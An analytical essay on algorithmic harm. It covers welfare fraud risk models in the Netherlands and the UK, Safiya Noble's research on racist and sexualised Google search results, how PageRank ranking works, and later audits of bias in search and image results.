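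As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, the judgment depended on the circumstances of the case and decided little about fraud detection in general. The court warned that SyRI might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and noted that officials had used it only in poor neighbourhoods, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also saw no sign that the system used machine learning, although the law permitted it. Nobody knows how many people SyRI wrongly flagged, because the state had no duty to tell them.

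Rotterdam's welfare fraud score is much better understood, because journalists obtained the model itself. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year and investigated people near the top. Those investigated could have to hand over bank statements or let officials inspect their homes. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' opinions.

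The news organisation Lighthouse Reports, with WIRED and Dutch partners, published tests of Rotterdam's model in 2023. The journalists changed one characteristic of a recipient at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch could each raise it. The city had excluded ethnicity from the model, but questions about language are a close proxy for migration. Rotterdam's audit office had warned of this in 2021, and the city suspended the model that year.

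The model was trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations. Its records of "fraud" included honest mistakes, so it could score a person who had trouble with a Dutch form much like one who had cheated. Past findings were a proxy for fraud, much as foster placement was for abuse in Allegheny County. The journalists' tests show which traits raised the score, but not how many people the city investigated without good reason. Rotterdam offered no general compensation comparable to Robodebt's refunds.

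Someone can disprove a false debt with a payslip, but has no equivalent document for disproving a risk score. Access to evidence seems to matter a lot once people reach a court. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, including some about public benefits. In the resolved cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart cautions that this almost certainly reflects which cases get that far, so it does not prove that challengers would have won the others if they had been given such evidence.

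### Britain's fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still runs a predictive risk model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for the first payment. The department introduced the model in 2021, after auditors reported some 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in about 18 months. The model sends the requests it rates riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them.

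The Universal Credit advances model avoids several of the faults that did serious damage elsewhere. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and they do not see the score or know that the model picked the case. People who are refused can ask again, and the refusal does not end their underlying claim. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's own fairness assessment, the median delay for a genuine request is one day. That delay matters to someone without money for food, but it does much less harm than a false debt of several thousand pounds.

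The same assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Among those referred, the two groups were equally likely to have their requests refused. An invented example shows why people can disagree about whether that is fair.

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for an advance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred to staff | 200 | 300 |
| Refused as fraudulent | 50 | 75 |
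| Genuine, but delayed by a check | 150 | 225 |

A quarter of referrals in each group lead to a refusal, so the model does not seem to be flagging foreigners on weaker grounds. But honest foreign applicants are still about one and a half times as likely to face a check as other honest applicants. Both conclusions depend on staff judging the two groups' evidence equally well.

The results for older claimants are more clearly faulty. The model referred them more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct less often. The department conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but still concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination.

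The department had not tested for racial disparities because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about ethnicity. It will not analyse a characteristic unless at least 70 percent have answered the questions about it. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems "untestable for discrimination".

The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, closed its own inquiry in August 2026 (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After seeing classified information, it was satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That answers the charge that the department deliberately targets foreigners, but it does not explain why the model refers them more often. Allegheny County's tool had already shown that leaving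 out a characteristic does not equalise the scores.

The model's benefits are modest too. The head of the department told MPs that it led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and directly saved less than £5 million, or roughly £700 a request. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department would not say whether this exceeded what the model had cost. The model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks, and the department credits its wider controls with preventing much more.

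In October 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals had proved correct, and how the rates differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use the models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This answer is consistent with the fairness assessment only if a check on an advance does not count as a fraud investigation, a distinction that makes little difference to a claimant waiting for the money.

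Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff still making every decision. These reviews are much larger in scale than the checks on advances. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows that staff had examined more than a million claims by March 2025. CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* notes that the department has assumed about 30 percent of reviews will find something wrong, so about 70 percent of the people reviewed would have a correct claim. A better model could reduce that number, but it could also repeat Rotterdam's mistake if it only learned which claimants past reviewers had caught.

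### Poverty, migration and race

These cases support Eubanks's argument about class, but not simply because the people harmed were poor. Benefit agencies deal mostly with people on low incomes, so nearly everyone their software harms will be poor, however it works. The differences among claimants are more informative: income averaging hurt people with unstable work, South Africa's online-only rule shut out those without phones or internet access, and Dutch officials tried SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

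Evidence about how benefit systems treat migrants comes mainly from the risk models. The Dutch tax authority used citizenship directly, Rotterdam used language, and the British model refers foreigners more often for reasons that the department has not published. None of this measures race directly. The official findings in Michigan and Australia are about bad arithmetic and unlawful procedure, and do not establish that the software treated racial groups differently.

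It is also harder in these cases than in Indiana to show that automation increased inequality, because no study compares similar places with and without the software. Robodebt comes closest to showing it. The earlier manual checks could also produce wrong debts, but staff could not have sent out anything like 20,000 letters a week.

### Systems that did less harm

Lawsuits and news stories mostly concern systems that have gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often automated benefit systems fail. The British advances model became controversial mainly because campaigners spent years extracting documents about it, and the problems they found were far milder than Robodebt's.

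Australia has since fixed the arithmetic. From December 2020 it asked benefit recipients to report their pay when they received it, and began filling in their forms with figures employers send the tax office each payday. The software still matches tax and benefit records, but it now does so for the correct fortnight.

Accurate data can still produce wrong results if the rule applied to them is bad. Universal Credit uses a similar feed of monthly pay. When a payday fell on a weekend and an employer paid early, the software counted two months' wages in one month and cut the benefit. Four single mothers challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the department's refusal to correct for it was irrational.

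Togo used a machine-learning model to give out money rather than to look for fraud. During the pandemic its government had no register of poor households, so researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use, and the charity GiveDirectly paid the people it ranked as poorest. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in Nature in 2022 that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's alternative of choosing recipients by where they lived or what job they did. It wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a complete register would have. Like the South African grant, it could not reach anyone without a phone.

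## What did Noble find in Google's search results, and what produced it?

Courts and official inquiries made several benefit agencies explain how their software worked. Noble had no such explanation from Google, because the company keeps the details of its ranking secret and nobody can appeal against a page of search results. She relied on the results any user could see and saved pages of them as evidence.

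### The searches

In 2009 André Brock, a friend at the University of Michigan, told Noble to google "black girls" and see what happened. She later ran the same search while looking for activities to share with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page full of pornography. Her book dates this search to the autumn of 2010 in one place and to the spring of 2011 in another. On 18 September 2011 she saved the results page that she went on to analyse.

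In *Google Search*, Noble (2013) found that five of the first ten results were sexualised and three were blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women. Another was a site for a British rock band called Black Girls, whose members are white men. The advertisements beside the results were all sexual too. Noble had not typed "porn" or "sex", but in an excerpt from her book in Time she counts "sugary" twice, "teen" once and a crude word for female genitals four times on the page.

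On 25 January 2013 Noble tested autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query. The cover of her book shows nine suggestions for "why are black women so", including "angry", "loud", "mean" and "lazy", but also "attractive" and "confident". She searched Google Images for "ugly" that month, for "beautiful" in December 2014 and for "professor style" in September 2015. She was signed in to her own account for the last search, and complains that the results still left out people who looked like her. The searches for "ugly" and "beautiful" were almost two years apart, so comparing them is less informative than if she had done both on the same day.

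Kabir Ali, a Black high-school student in Virginia, made a better comparison in June 2016, when he posted a video of himself searching Google Images for "three black teenagers". The search brought up police mugshots. He then changed "black" to "white" and got pictures of smiling friends. He ran both searches within moments of each other and changed only one word, so his location and search history can't explain the difference.

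### Reading one page closely

Noble's form of close reading is critical discourse analysis, which she takes from the linguist Norman Fairclough. The researcher describes the words and images in a text, interprets how people produce and receive them, and then explains them by the society they come from. Noble described the wording of the results and clicked through to the top result and the first advertisement. She considered how ranking and advertising had placed them on the page, then compared them with older images of Black women, especially the "Jezebel", a stereotype of sexual insatiability that slaveholders used to excuse rape. In her doctoral dissertation, *Searching for black girls*, Noble (2012) combined this method with content analysis, in which a researcher sorts material into categories.

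Unlike a count, Noble's method can explain why a result demeans people. Someone counting pornographic pages would mark the rock band as harmless, but Noble notices that its members, who are white men, take up one of the ten places on a page that is supposed to be about Black girls.

But a close reading of one page cannot show how much of the problem was due to race, because Noble's 2013 article has no matching count for "white girls" from the same day. Noble reports in Time that in 2013 the results for Asian, Latina and white girls also commercialised them, sexualised them or treated them as curiosities. Pornographers commonly call adult women "girls", so some of what she found in 2011 probably came from that word.

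She also chose her queries because they gave troubling results, so even a much longer list could not show how often searches about race or gender go wrong.

Noble's students also ran these searches, which weakens the objection that she was a single observer. *What Search Engines Say About Women* (Noble, 2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*, describes how she asked her university students to search for "black girls" in class. They tried quotation marks and checked that nobody was signed in to Gmail, in case someone's past searches were affecting the results. One year the top result was a pornography site, and after that site closed, another took its place. This is better evidence of a pattern than a single site staying on top would have been, because one site might have got there through a clever trick. Noble also used her website to invite readers to try such searches. But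 she did not publish a tally of what students or readers found, and all the classes were in the Midwest.

Results also vary with the searcher's location, history and settings, including whether a pornography filter is on. Noble had expected her years of reading Black feminist texts online to improve her results, but they had not. Google began personalising results for all users in December 2009, so Noble was wrong to write in her 2013 article that it had not yet launched its personalisation tools when she did the study. She cites a 2011 study of the practice in the same article. Still, personalisation is unlikely to explain why a whole class of students and their teacher all saw pornography.

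Nobody outside Google knows how many people saw these pages, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. Google has records of how many people searched for "black girls" and what they clicked on, though it could not easily tell how many were children. Without those records, Noble could not estimate the size of the harm, and outsiders could not check the obvious defence that most people who searched for those words wanted pornography.

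### From a query to a ranked page

A search engine begins by matching words. It looks for the query in a page's title, text and address, and in the wording of links to the page from other sites. A pornography site with "black girls" in its title matches that query very well, while a charity for Black teenagers with a different name may match poorly, even if it would help a girl more.

Many pages match, so the engine has to put them in order. Google originally did this with PageRank, for which Brin and Page gave the formula in their 1998 paper:

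PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

PR(A) is the score of page A, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to it, and C is the number of links leaving each of those pages. They usually set d at 0.85. Every page therefore starts with 0.15 and divides 85 percent of its score equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose a pornography company runs a main site and ten supporting sites. Each supporting site links only to the main one, which links back to all ten. Three small blogs link only to a community site for Black girls, and nobody links to the blogs. For simplicity, each site is a single page.

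Each blog scores 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The community site gets its own 0.15 plus three times 0.1275, which makes 0.53. The company's sites feed each other, so one has to solve two equations together, with M for the main site and S for a supporting site:

S = 0.15 + 0.85 × M/10

M = 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × S

| Site | Links pointing to it | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Company's main site | 10 | 5.14 |
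| Each supporting site | 1 | 0.59 |
| Community site | 3 | 0.53 |
| Each small blog | 0 | 0.15 |

The main site scores almost ten times as much as the community site, and even the company's supporting sites score slightly higher than the community site. The company has not paid Google anything. It benefits partly from having more sites and partly from linking them in a circle, so that most of the score the main site passes on comes back to it. If the community site linked back to its three blogs, its score would rise to 1.92. A company that owns a network of sites can easily arrange such links, while volunteers may not know that links matter.

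Google has changed its ranking many times since 1998 and tries to detect networks built to deceive it. The example therefore explains how an industry can gain an advantage from links, but not how much links contributed to the page Noble saved in 2011.

Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means improving a site's place in the unpaid results. Specialists rewrite its text, rearrange its pages and get other sites to link to it. People can also use links for a joke or a protest. In 2005 a search for "miserable failure" led to a page about President George W. Bush, because many people had linked to it with those words. Noble uses the common name for this, "Google bombing".

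Clicking on a Google result, or ignoring it, also affects later results, according to a writer for the trade publication Search Engine Watch whom Noble quotes. In 2023 a Google vice-president confirmed, in the US government's monopoly case against the company, that it uses records of clicks in ranking. This supports one of Noble's best arguments. In a 2013 article, she points out that even if every Black girl searched for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them. A ranking that learns from clicks will then tend to give the girls what the larger group wanted.

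By contrast, Google sold advertisements through AdWords, its advertising service at the time. A business chose keywords, set a daily budget, and paid when someone clicked on its advertisement. Until 2014, Google allowed sexually explicit advertisements, so it could earn money directly when a search for "black girls" led to a click on a pornographic one.

### What Noble infers about money

Google has long said that buying advertisements does not improve a site's place in the unpaid results. Noble says these results "are in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm", but she doesn't show it. That would take evidence such as a site rising in the unpaid results because its owner had started buying advertisements. She also describes AdWords as working "in tandem" with PageRank, which blurs the difference between paying Google for an advertisement and paying a consultant to improve a website.

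Noble's best evidence that Google's commercial interests affect its results is a 2010 report in which the campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused Google of placing its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above those of competitors. Even if Google did this, it does not show that Google also promoted its advertisers' pornography.

The Bitch article makes a similar leap. Noble searched for "women's magazines" and gave up on the eleventh page without finding Bitch. She attributes the success of titles such as Cosmopolitan partly to the ability of their owner, Hearst, to "purchase its way to the top", and partly to the links among Hearst's many publications. Either those links or Cosmopolitan's far larger readership could account for much of that success.

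Even without the claim about advertisers, Noble can argue that money shapes what people find. Pornography companies can afford SEO and can link their many sites to one another. That gives them an advantage over a volunteer's blog even if Google doesn't sell its unpaid rankings. An infographic Google released in early 2013 mentioned more than 200 ranking factors, but Google keeps the weight of each secret, so outsiders can't tell whether links, wording or clicks did most to put pornography at the top in 2011.

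### Dylann Roof's search

In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In a manifesto quoted in Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof’s Fateful Google Search*, he wrote that the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old, had led him to type "black on White crime" into Google. The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page of murders of white people by Black people.

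Noble (2017) contrasts this with what a good library might have given him. According to FBI figures, people who attack white or Black Americans are usually the same race as their victims. Google did not lead him to those figures, or to any history of the racist myth he was reading.

Nobody can check what Google showed Roof, because he probably searched in about 2013 and there is no public archive of past rankings, as WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) explains. "The first website I came to" could also mean the first one he opened, rather than the top result.

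His account is plausible, though, because of how search engines match words. Noble says in Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results* that the phrase "black on white crime" tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites. A criminologist would be more likely to use other words for the same subject. Someone who searches with a racist group's vocabulary is therefore likely to find that group's pages. Consistent with this, NPR found that the same query still brought up several white supremacist websites after Google had changed its algorithm, according to the teachers' magazine Learning for Justice.

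Advertising explains this case less well. Pacific Standard's reviewer repeats Noble's argument that first-page results are typically "highly optimized advertising-related content" but offers no evidence that the Council paid for its place in the results.

It is even harder to know how much the search changed Roof. His lawyer, David Bruck, told the jury that all of Roof's motivation came from the internet, but Bruck was trying to save him from a death sentence. Roof may have been looking for confirmation, and might have scrolled past any FBI result to find it. Noble does not claim that better results would have prevented the murders.

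### Google's answer

Google's general defence is that its results reflect what is on the web and how people use it. The company had to make that case early on, when Jewish organisations complained that a search for "Jew" returned antisemitic sites. Fortune (2016) recounts that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, was appalled by the results in 2004 but said that imposing his own view on the world would be "a bad technology practice". Instead, Google posted a notice explaining that computers determined the ranking from thousands of factors, and suggested searching for "Jewish people". The company would remove pages only where the law required it.

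Such restraint makes sense because a company that moved pages up or down according to its own morals would have great power over what people read. In 2012, 83 percent of search engine users used Google, according to the Pew survey that Noble cites.

Noble argues that this dominance makes Google more responsible. When USA Today asked her about Google's claim that the results for "three black teenagers" were beyond its control, she replied, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?" She points out that Google was able to intervene, since it filtered out neo-Nazi pages in Germany and France. Google's 2013 infographic also described employees designing and testing the ranking. Noble argues that critics don't need to understand the code, just as people can criticise a racist television programme without knowing how to build a television.

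Noble is right that ranking is a choice. The web has no inherent order, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give links, clicks and the reliability of a source. She also argues that it doesn't matter whether most searchers wanted pornography, because people who typed only "black girls" had not asked for it. This is a strong point about design, since adults who want pornography can easily add a word to their query, but a child who comes across it unexpectedly can't unsee it.

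It is less clear how Google should rank pages once it stops claiming to be neutral. Moving pornography down in the results for "black girls" requires little political judgement, but deciding which pages about race and crime deserve the first ten places requires much more. Noble proposes public search engines and the break-up of Google, both of which concern who should make such decisions.

### Repair in 2012

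Noble's writings disagree about when in 2012 pornography stopped dominating the results for "black girls".

| Date | Results for "black girls", as Noble reported them |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A pornography site came first |
| September 2011 | Five of the first ten results were sexualised |
| 15 April 2012 | Pornography was "no longer the primary source of information" |
| August 2012 | Pornography no longer filled the first places |
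| End of 2012 | The first result was a site whose name called Black girls "easy" |
| 2017 | Far fewer results were pornographic than in 2011 |

The April date comes from a note added to a copy of the Bitch article, apparently by Noble, which ends by thanking Google. Her book gives August, about five months after the article appeared. (The publisher's description of Noble's book still presented the explicit results as current in 2018, although her introduction says they had mostly gone.)

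Noble mentions Panda, an update that lowered the ranking of low-quality sites, as a possible cause. But Google first released Panda in February 2011, seven months before she saved her page of results, so only a later revision could explain the change. A general clean-up should also have improved results for other groups, but Noble found that results for Latina and Asian women were still sexualised after August 2012.

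Google's staff may have adjusted the results for this one query, perhaps because of Noble's article, though she says she can't tell whether it influenced them. Or better pages may have become easier to find. Black Girls Rock!, a charity for young women of colour, was already high on the first page in the semester when she wrote the article, because a campaign for its television special was drawing visitors to its site. If that explains the improvement, results for other groups may have improved less because no organisation with a matching name had a television special.

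Noble sees a pattern in which Google denies responsibility, fixes the result that embarrassed it and leaves the rest. Other cases fit this pattern. In 2009 Google Images returned a picture of Michelle Obama altered to look like a monkey, and Google moved it down after the White House protested. In December 2016, twelve years after Brin refused to intervene, the top result for "Did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a white supremacist site. Google changed its algorithm after press reports, and a page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum became the top result, according to Fortune (2016).

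Even then, Google may not have been responsible for the whole change. Fortune cites Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered the company for years, as saying that a controversy can change results by itself, because many people run the search and click on different pages. The same could have happened with "three black teenagers". One of Ali's followers reported that a similar search for white teenagers now included a picture of a criminal, and that the pictures of Black teenagers included more wholesome ones. Noble took this as an adjustment by Google, but news sites had also just published many pages containing those words and pictures.

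These cases show that Google could correct particular results, sometimes within days. That weakens any claim that a search engine must demean Black women, as well as Google's claim that the results were beyond its control. The cases are weaker evidence that Google fixes only what embarrasses it. Outsiders hear about a bad result mainly when it becomes news, so Noble's list would miss any that Google fixed quietly. A fair test would follow a long list of demeaning results over time to see whether those that reached the news improved sooner than the others. Noble saved too few pages for that, though researchers have since audited search engines on a larger scale.

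## Do later tests of search engines and AI models support Noble?

Noble relied on a handful of searches, but later researchers ran thousands and compared the results with employment statistics or with results for other groups. Some also ran experiments to test Noble's assumption that seeing such results changes what people believe.

### How researchers test a search engine

The same search can return different results for two people, or for one person who repeats it, so an auditor has to separate the effect of the search terms from everything else. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes a system for doing this, in which a program operates an ordinary browser and scrolls through the results as a person would. Before each query, the program deletes cookies and other traces of past searches so that they don't affect the results. All the browsers start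 each search in the same minute, because results change over time. They run on many machines with different internet addresses, and differences in the results from identical machines show how much results vary by chance.

Suppose ten clean browsers search for "Black girls" while ten others search for "white girls". If each of the first ten gets four to six sexualised results and each of the others gets none or one, the word "Black" is the most likely cause. But if the first ten get between zero and six, one saved page with five sexualised results, such as Noble's, is weak evidence of what other people saw. Her students' searches in class were a rough version of this repeated test, but had no comparison group.

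Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found only two of the factors it tested, browsing history and location, significantly changed Google's results. The searches in Noble's class covered a range of browsing histories but only one region.

Clean browsers have a drawback too. They show what Google gives a stranger, and the researcher still has to choose the query.

### Adverts that suggested an arrest

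A Google search for the name of Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, brought up an advert suggesting that she had an arrest record, though she had none. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney then searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google's adverts. Names given mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, brought up arrest adverts in 81 to 86 percent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. For names given mainly to white babies, such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29 percent on the first site and 0 to 60 percent on the second.

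The average gap was much smaller than these names suggest. On the site with more adverts, a name associated with Black people was 25 percent more likely to bring up an arrest advert. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that brought up arrest adverts in 81 percent of searches on one site and all searches on the other. The adverts also had little to do with real arrests. Sweeney gives the example of three women named Jill. Instant Checkmate, the company behind the adverts, held arrest records for all three, but its adverts for them were neutral.

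Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. Google said that advertisers choose their own keywords and that its system "does not conduct any racial profiling". Both statements could be true. An advertiser can supply several versions of an advert, and software can learn which one people click on most. If people click on the arrest version more often when the name sounds Black, the software will show it more often with such names, even without any data on race. Outsiders can't check whether this happened without Google's click records.

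Sweeney's results are good evidence for part of Noble's argument about money, but they concern adverts and not the unpaid results.

### Pictures of people at work

Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google image results with American employment statistics in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 jobs, then kept the 45 jobs for which labellers could reliably tell whether the pictures showed men or women. They estimated that women would appear in about 45 percent of the pictures for a job in which half the workers are women.

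The image results were much less accurate for some jobs. Women were 27 percent of American chief executives but 11 percent of those pictured, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). But chief executives are an extreme case, and Kay and colleagues describe the overall results as close to reality. Their evidence that Google exaggerated stereotypes, by making male-dominated jobs look even more male, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

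Metaxa and colleagues repeated and extended the study in *An Image of Society* (2021), and also looked at race. People of colour appeared in 16 percent of the pictures for a job in which they were 22 percent of the workers. Women appeared in 84 percent as many pictures as their share of the workers would predict, and people of colour in 73 percent as many.

In the largest of these studies, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "neighbour", and compared 685 of the occupations with official statistics. They scored each from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and the table converts these scores into percentages.

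| | Year of images | Women among workers | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 2013 | 50% | about 45% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | 2020 | 50% | 42% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 2020 | 46% | 42.5% |

All three studies found that women were underrepresented by three to eight percentage points. The table does not show that the gap widened after 2013, because the margin of error around the first estimate runs from 39 to 48 percent.

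Pew Research Center (2018) also found that men were overrepresented in Google's pictures, both overall and for most of the jobs it examined. But the pictures made many jobs look more mixed by gender than they were, which counts against Noble. At least 80 percent of workers were of one gender in 38 percent of the jobs, but the pictures were that lopsided for only 21 percent, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

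Noble was concerned with how search results depict women as well as how many they include. Kay and colleagues similarly found that many of the women in pictures of construction workers were sexualised caricatures, which they called the "sexy construction worker problem". Across all the jobs, people rated pictures of the gender less common in each job as less professional and more inappropriate. The ratings can't show whether the pictures were worse or the raters were prejudiced.

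Most of these audits count women and people of colour separately, so they can't show whether Black women fare worse than either group as a whole, a question central to Noble's argument. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 audits, including 25 of search engines, and identified such combinations of identities as a gap that future audits should address.

### What people really search for

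For *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches that 643 American adults had made in 2020, rather than choosing queries themselves. Under 5 percent were open-ended searches that bring up pictures of people, such as "tuxedo" or "exercise", and fashion was the largest category among these. Most of the rest were for things or for particular people, such as celebrities. Searches for occupations, which most earlier audits had relied on, are therefore a small part of what people look for.

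For a sample of these searches, Google and Bing showed women and men about equally often, but mostly showed people with light skin. On a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10, about two-thirds of the people in the pictures scored 3 or less. Gleason and colleagues had no figures for the population's skin tones, so they compared this with the middle of the scale. About 59 percent of Americans are white, so some of the skew probably reflects the country's population.

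Gleason and colleagues would have excluded Noble's best-known query on two grounds. They dropped queries that named a race or gender, because such words limit who can appear in the results, and 659 queries that returned sexual images, to spare the workers who labelled the pictures. Their finding of no gender gap is good evidence about everyday searches, but it doesn't address Noble's complaint about sexualised results. They also found that Black participants were more likely to add "Black" to their searches, perhaps because they did not otherwise find people who looked like them.

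A more recent audit shows that search results can still favour men. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, searched Google Images for Holocaust victims from 35 locations, with a browser they cleaned after every query. The researchers expected to see more women and children than men, because museums and the press have often emphasised women and children, but they found mostly men.

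### The labels Google gave to faces

Google also let people search with a picture, and returned a label and similar images. In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) submitted each of 24,100 pictures of people twice, once in full and once cropped to the face.

Some labels gave the person's gender, which was wrong for 12 percent of Asian men, 8 percent of Indian men, 7 percent of Black men and 2 percent of white men. For women in every group, the error rate was 2 or 3 percent. Google was more likely to use "bad" for Black people than for white men, and less likely to use "smart" for women. But it was also more likely to use both "beautiful" and "ugly" for Black people, which suggests that it used more words about their looks in general, not only insulting ones.

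Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya tested 39 adjectives against age, gender and four racial groups. With that many comparisons, about a dozen would look significant by chance. They report more than 60 significant results, so the overall pattern is real, though any single result could be due to chance.

Their finding that white men received the most varied labels is weaker. White people were the largest racial group in the collection, and a larger set of pictures tends to produce a wider range of labels even if Google treats everyone alike. The racial categories are also uncertain, because software assigned them before a person checked them.

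### "Black girls" after the repair

In 2020, eight years after Noble's article in *Bitch*, an ordinary Google search for "Black girls" led to charities such as Black Girls Code. Reporters at The Markup (2020) tried the same words in Keyword Planner, the tool that suggests search terms to Google's advertisers. It returned 435 suggestions, and Google's own filter classed 203 of them as adult. Many of the other 232 were pornographic too. Searches for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups, also returned mostly pornographic terms, but "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

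This supports Noble's view that Google fixes the fault people complain about and leaves similar ones elsewhere. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that Google was reflecting the internet, because pornography companies had produced more material matching those words. That could explain the suggestions for Black girls but not the empty list for white girls, which looks more like a block that somebody had set up for only one group. Google did not say why the list was empty.

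Image searches for "Latina teenager" took even longer to improve. A woman complained in 2019 that the results were sexualised, while those for "teen" showed ordinary teenage life. Google announced a fix in 2022, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Noble had noticed the same problem with Latina women ten years earlier. Google said it was using BERT, a language model, to judge whether someone was looking for explicit material, and that unexpected explicit or shocking results had fallen by 30 percent in a year. This fix was more general than before, so it can help groups that nobody has complained about, which counts against the idea that Google only fixes individual results that embarrass it.

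Google has also overcorrected. It blocked Keyword Planner's suggestions for any race or ethnicity combined with "girls" or "boys", so the tool would not help a company that wanted to sell books to Black girls. After Google's Photos service labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company stopped the service from finding gorillas.

The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) examines the tool advertisers use to pick YouTube videos for their ads. It reports that Google was blocking 32 percent of a list of terms about racial and social justice. After the reporters contacted the company, the share rose to 83.9 percent, and the newly blocked terms included "Black excellence". Google also made blocked terms look the same as terms with no matching videos, which makes the test harder to repeat.

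### Do skewed results change what people think?

Kay and colleagues asked people what share of the workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people image search results with an altered mix of men and women, and asked again. The pictures accounted for about 7 percent of the second answer, so someone who saw only women would give an estimate roughly seven points higher than someone who saw only men. This effect is small, and people's first estimates had been fairly accurate. Metaxa and colleagues found a similar shift. Changing the mix of genders and races also affected how interested people were in a job and whether they expected to feel valued in it.

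In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 37 countries, then repeated the search three months later for 52 countries. The results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. About 90 percent of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland.

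They then showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure trades, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For each trade, a participant saw either nine men for every woman or equal numbers, matching the two groups of countries. Participants named a woman as the more likely member of the trade in 31 percent of answers after seeing the male-dominated pictures, compared with 58 percent after the balanced ones. When choosing between a man and a woman for a job in the trade, they picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing balanced pictures.

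However, the male-dominated pictures did not significantly change people's views. People had already assumed that these workers were men, and the balanced pictures changed their minds. This suggests that biased results mostly kept an existing assumption in place. In a second experiment, with 137 people, male-dominated pictures did strengthen the assumption, but majority-female pictures had about three times as much effect in the other direction. In a third, with 128 people, pictures of women again led people to choose women more often.

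Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 450 Americans to run searches themselves, and 423 finished. Each looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News, except for a control group that searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. Those who had searched for pictures had stronger gender associations than those who had searched for text. The study measured the strength of the association in either direction, so linking nurses more firmly with women counted as much as linking carpenters more firmly with men.

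Together, the experiments support Noble's claim that search results can affect beliefs. But almost all of them are about gender at work, and they measure beliefs soon after people see the results. Nobody has measured how years of sexualised results affect Black girls or the way other people treat them, and it would be unethical to test this by showing children pornography.

It is also unclear what mix of people a search engine should show. Most nurses are women, so results that match reality will strengthen the stereotype, while an even split will misinform people about the profession. When Kay and colleagues asked people to rate image results and choose the best picture, participants preferred images that matched the stereotype. If people's clicks show the same preference, a ranking that learns from clicks will push results towards stereotypes, even if nobody at the company wants that.

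### From search engines to generative AI

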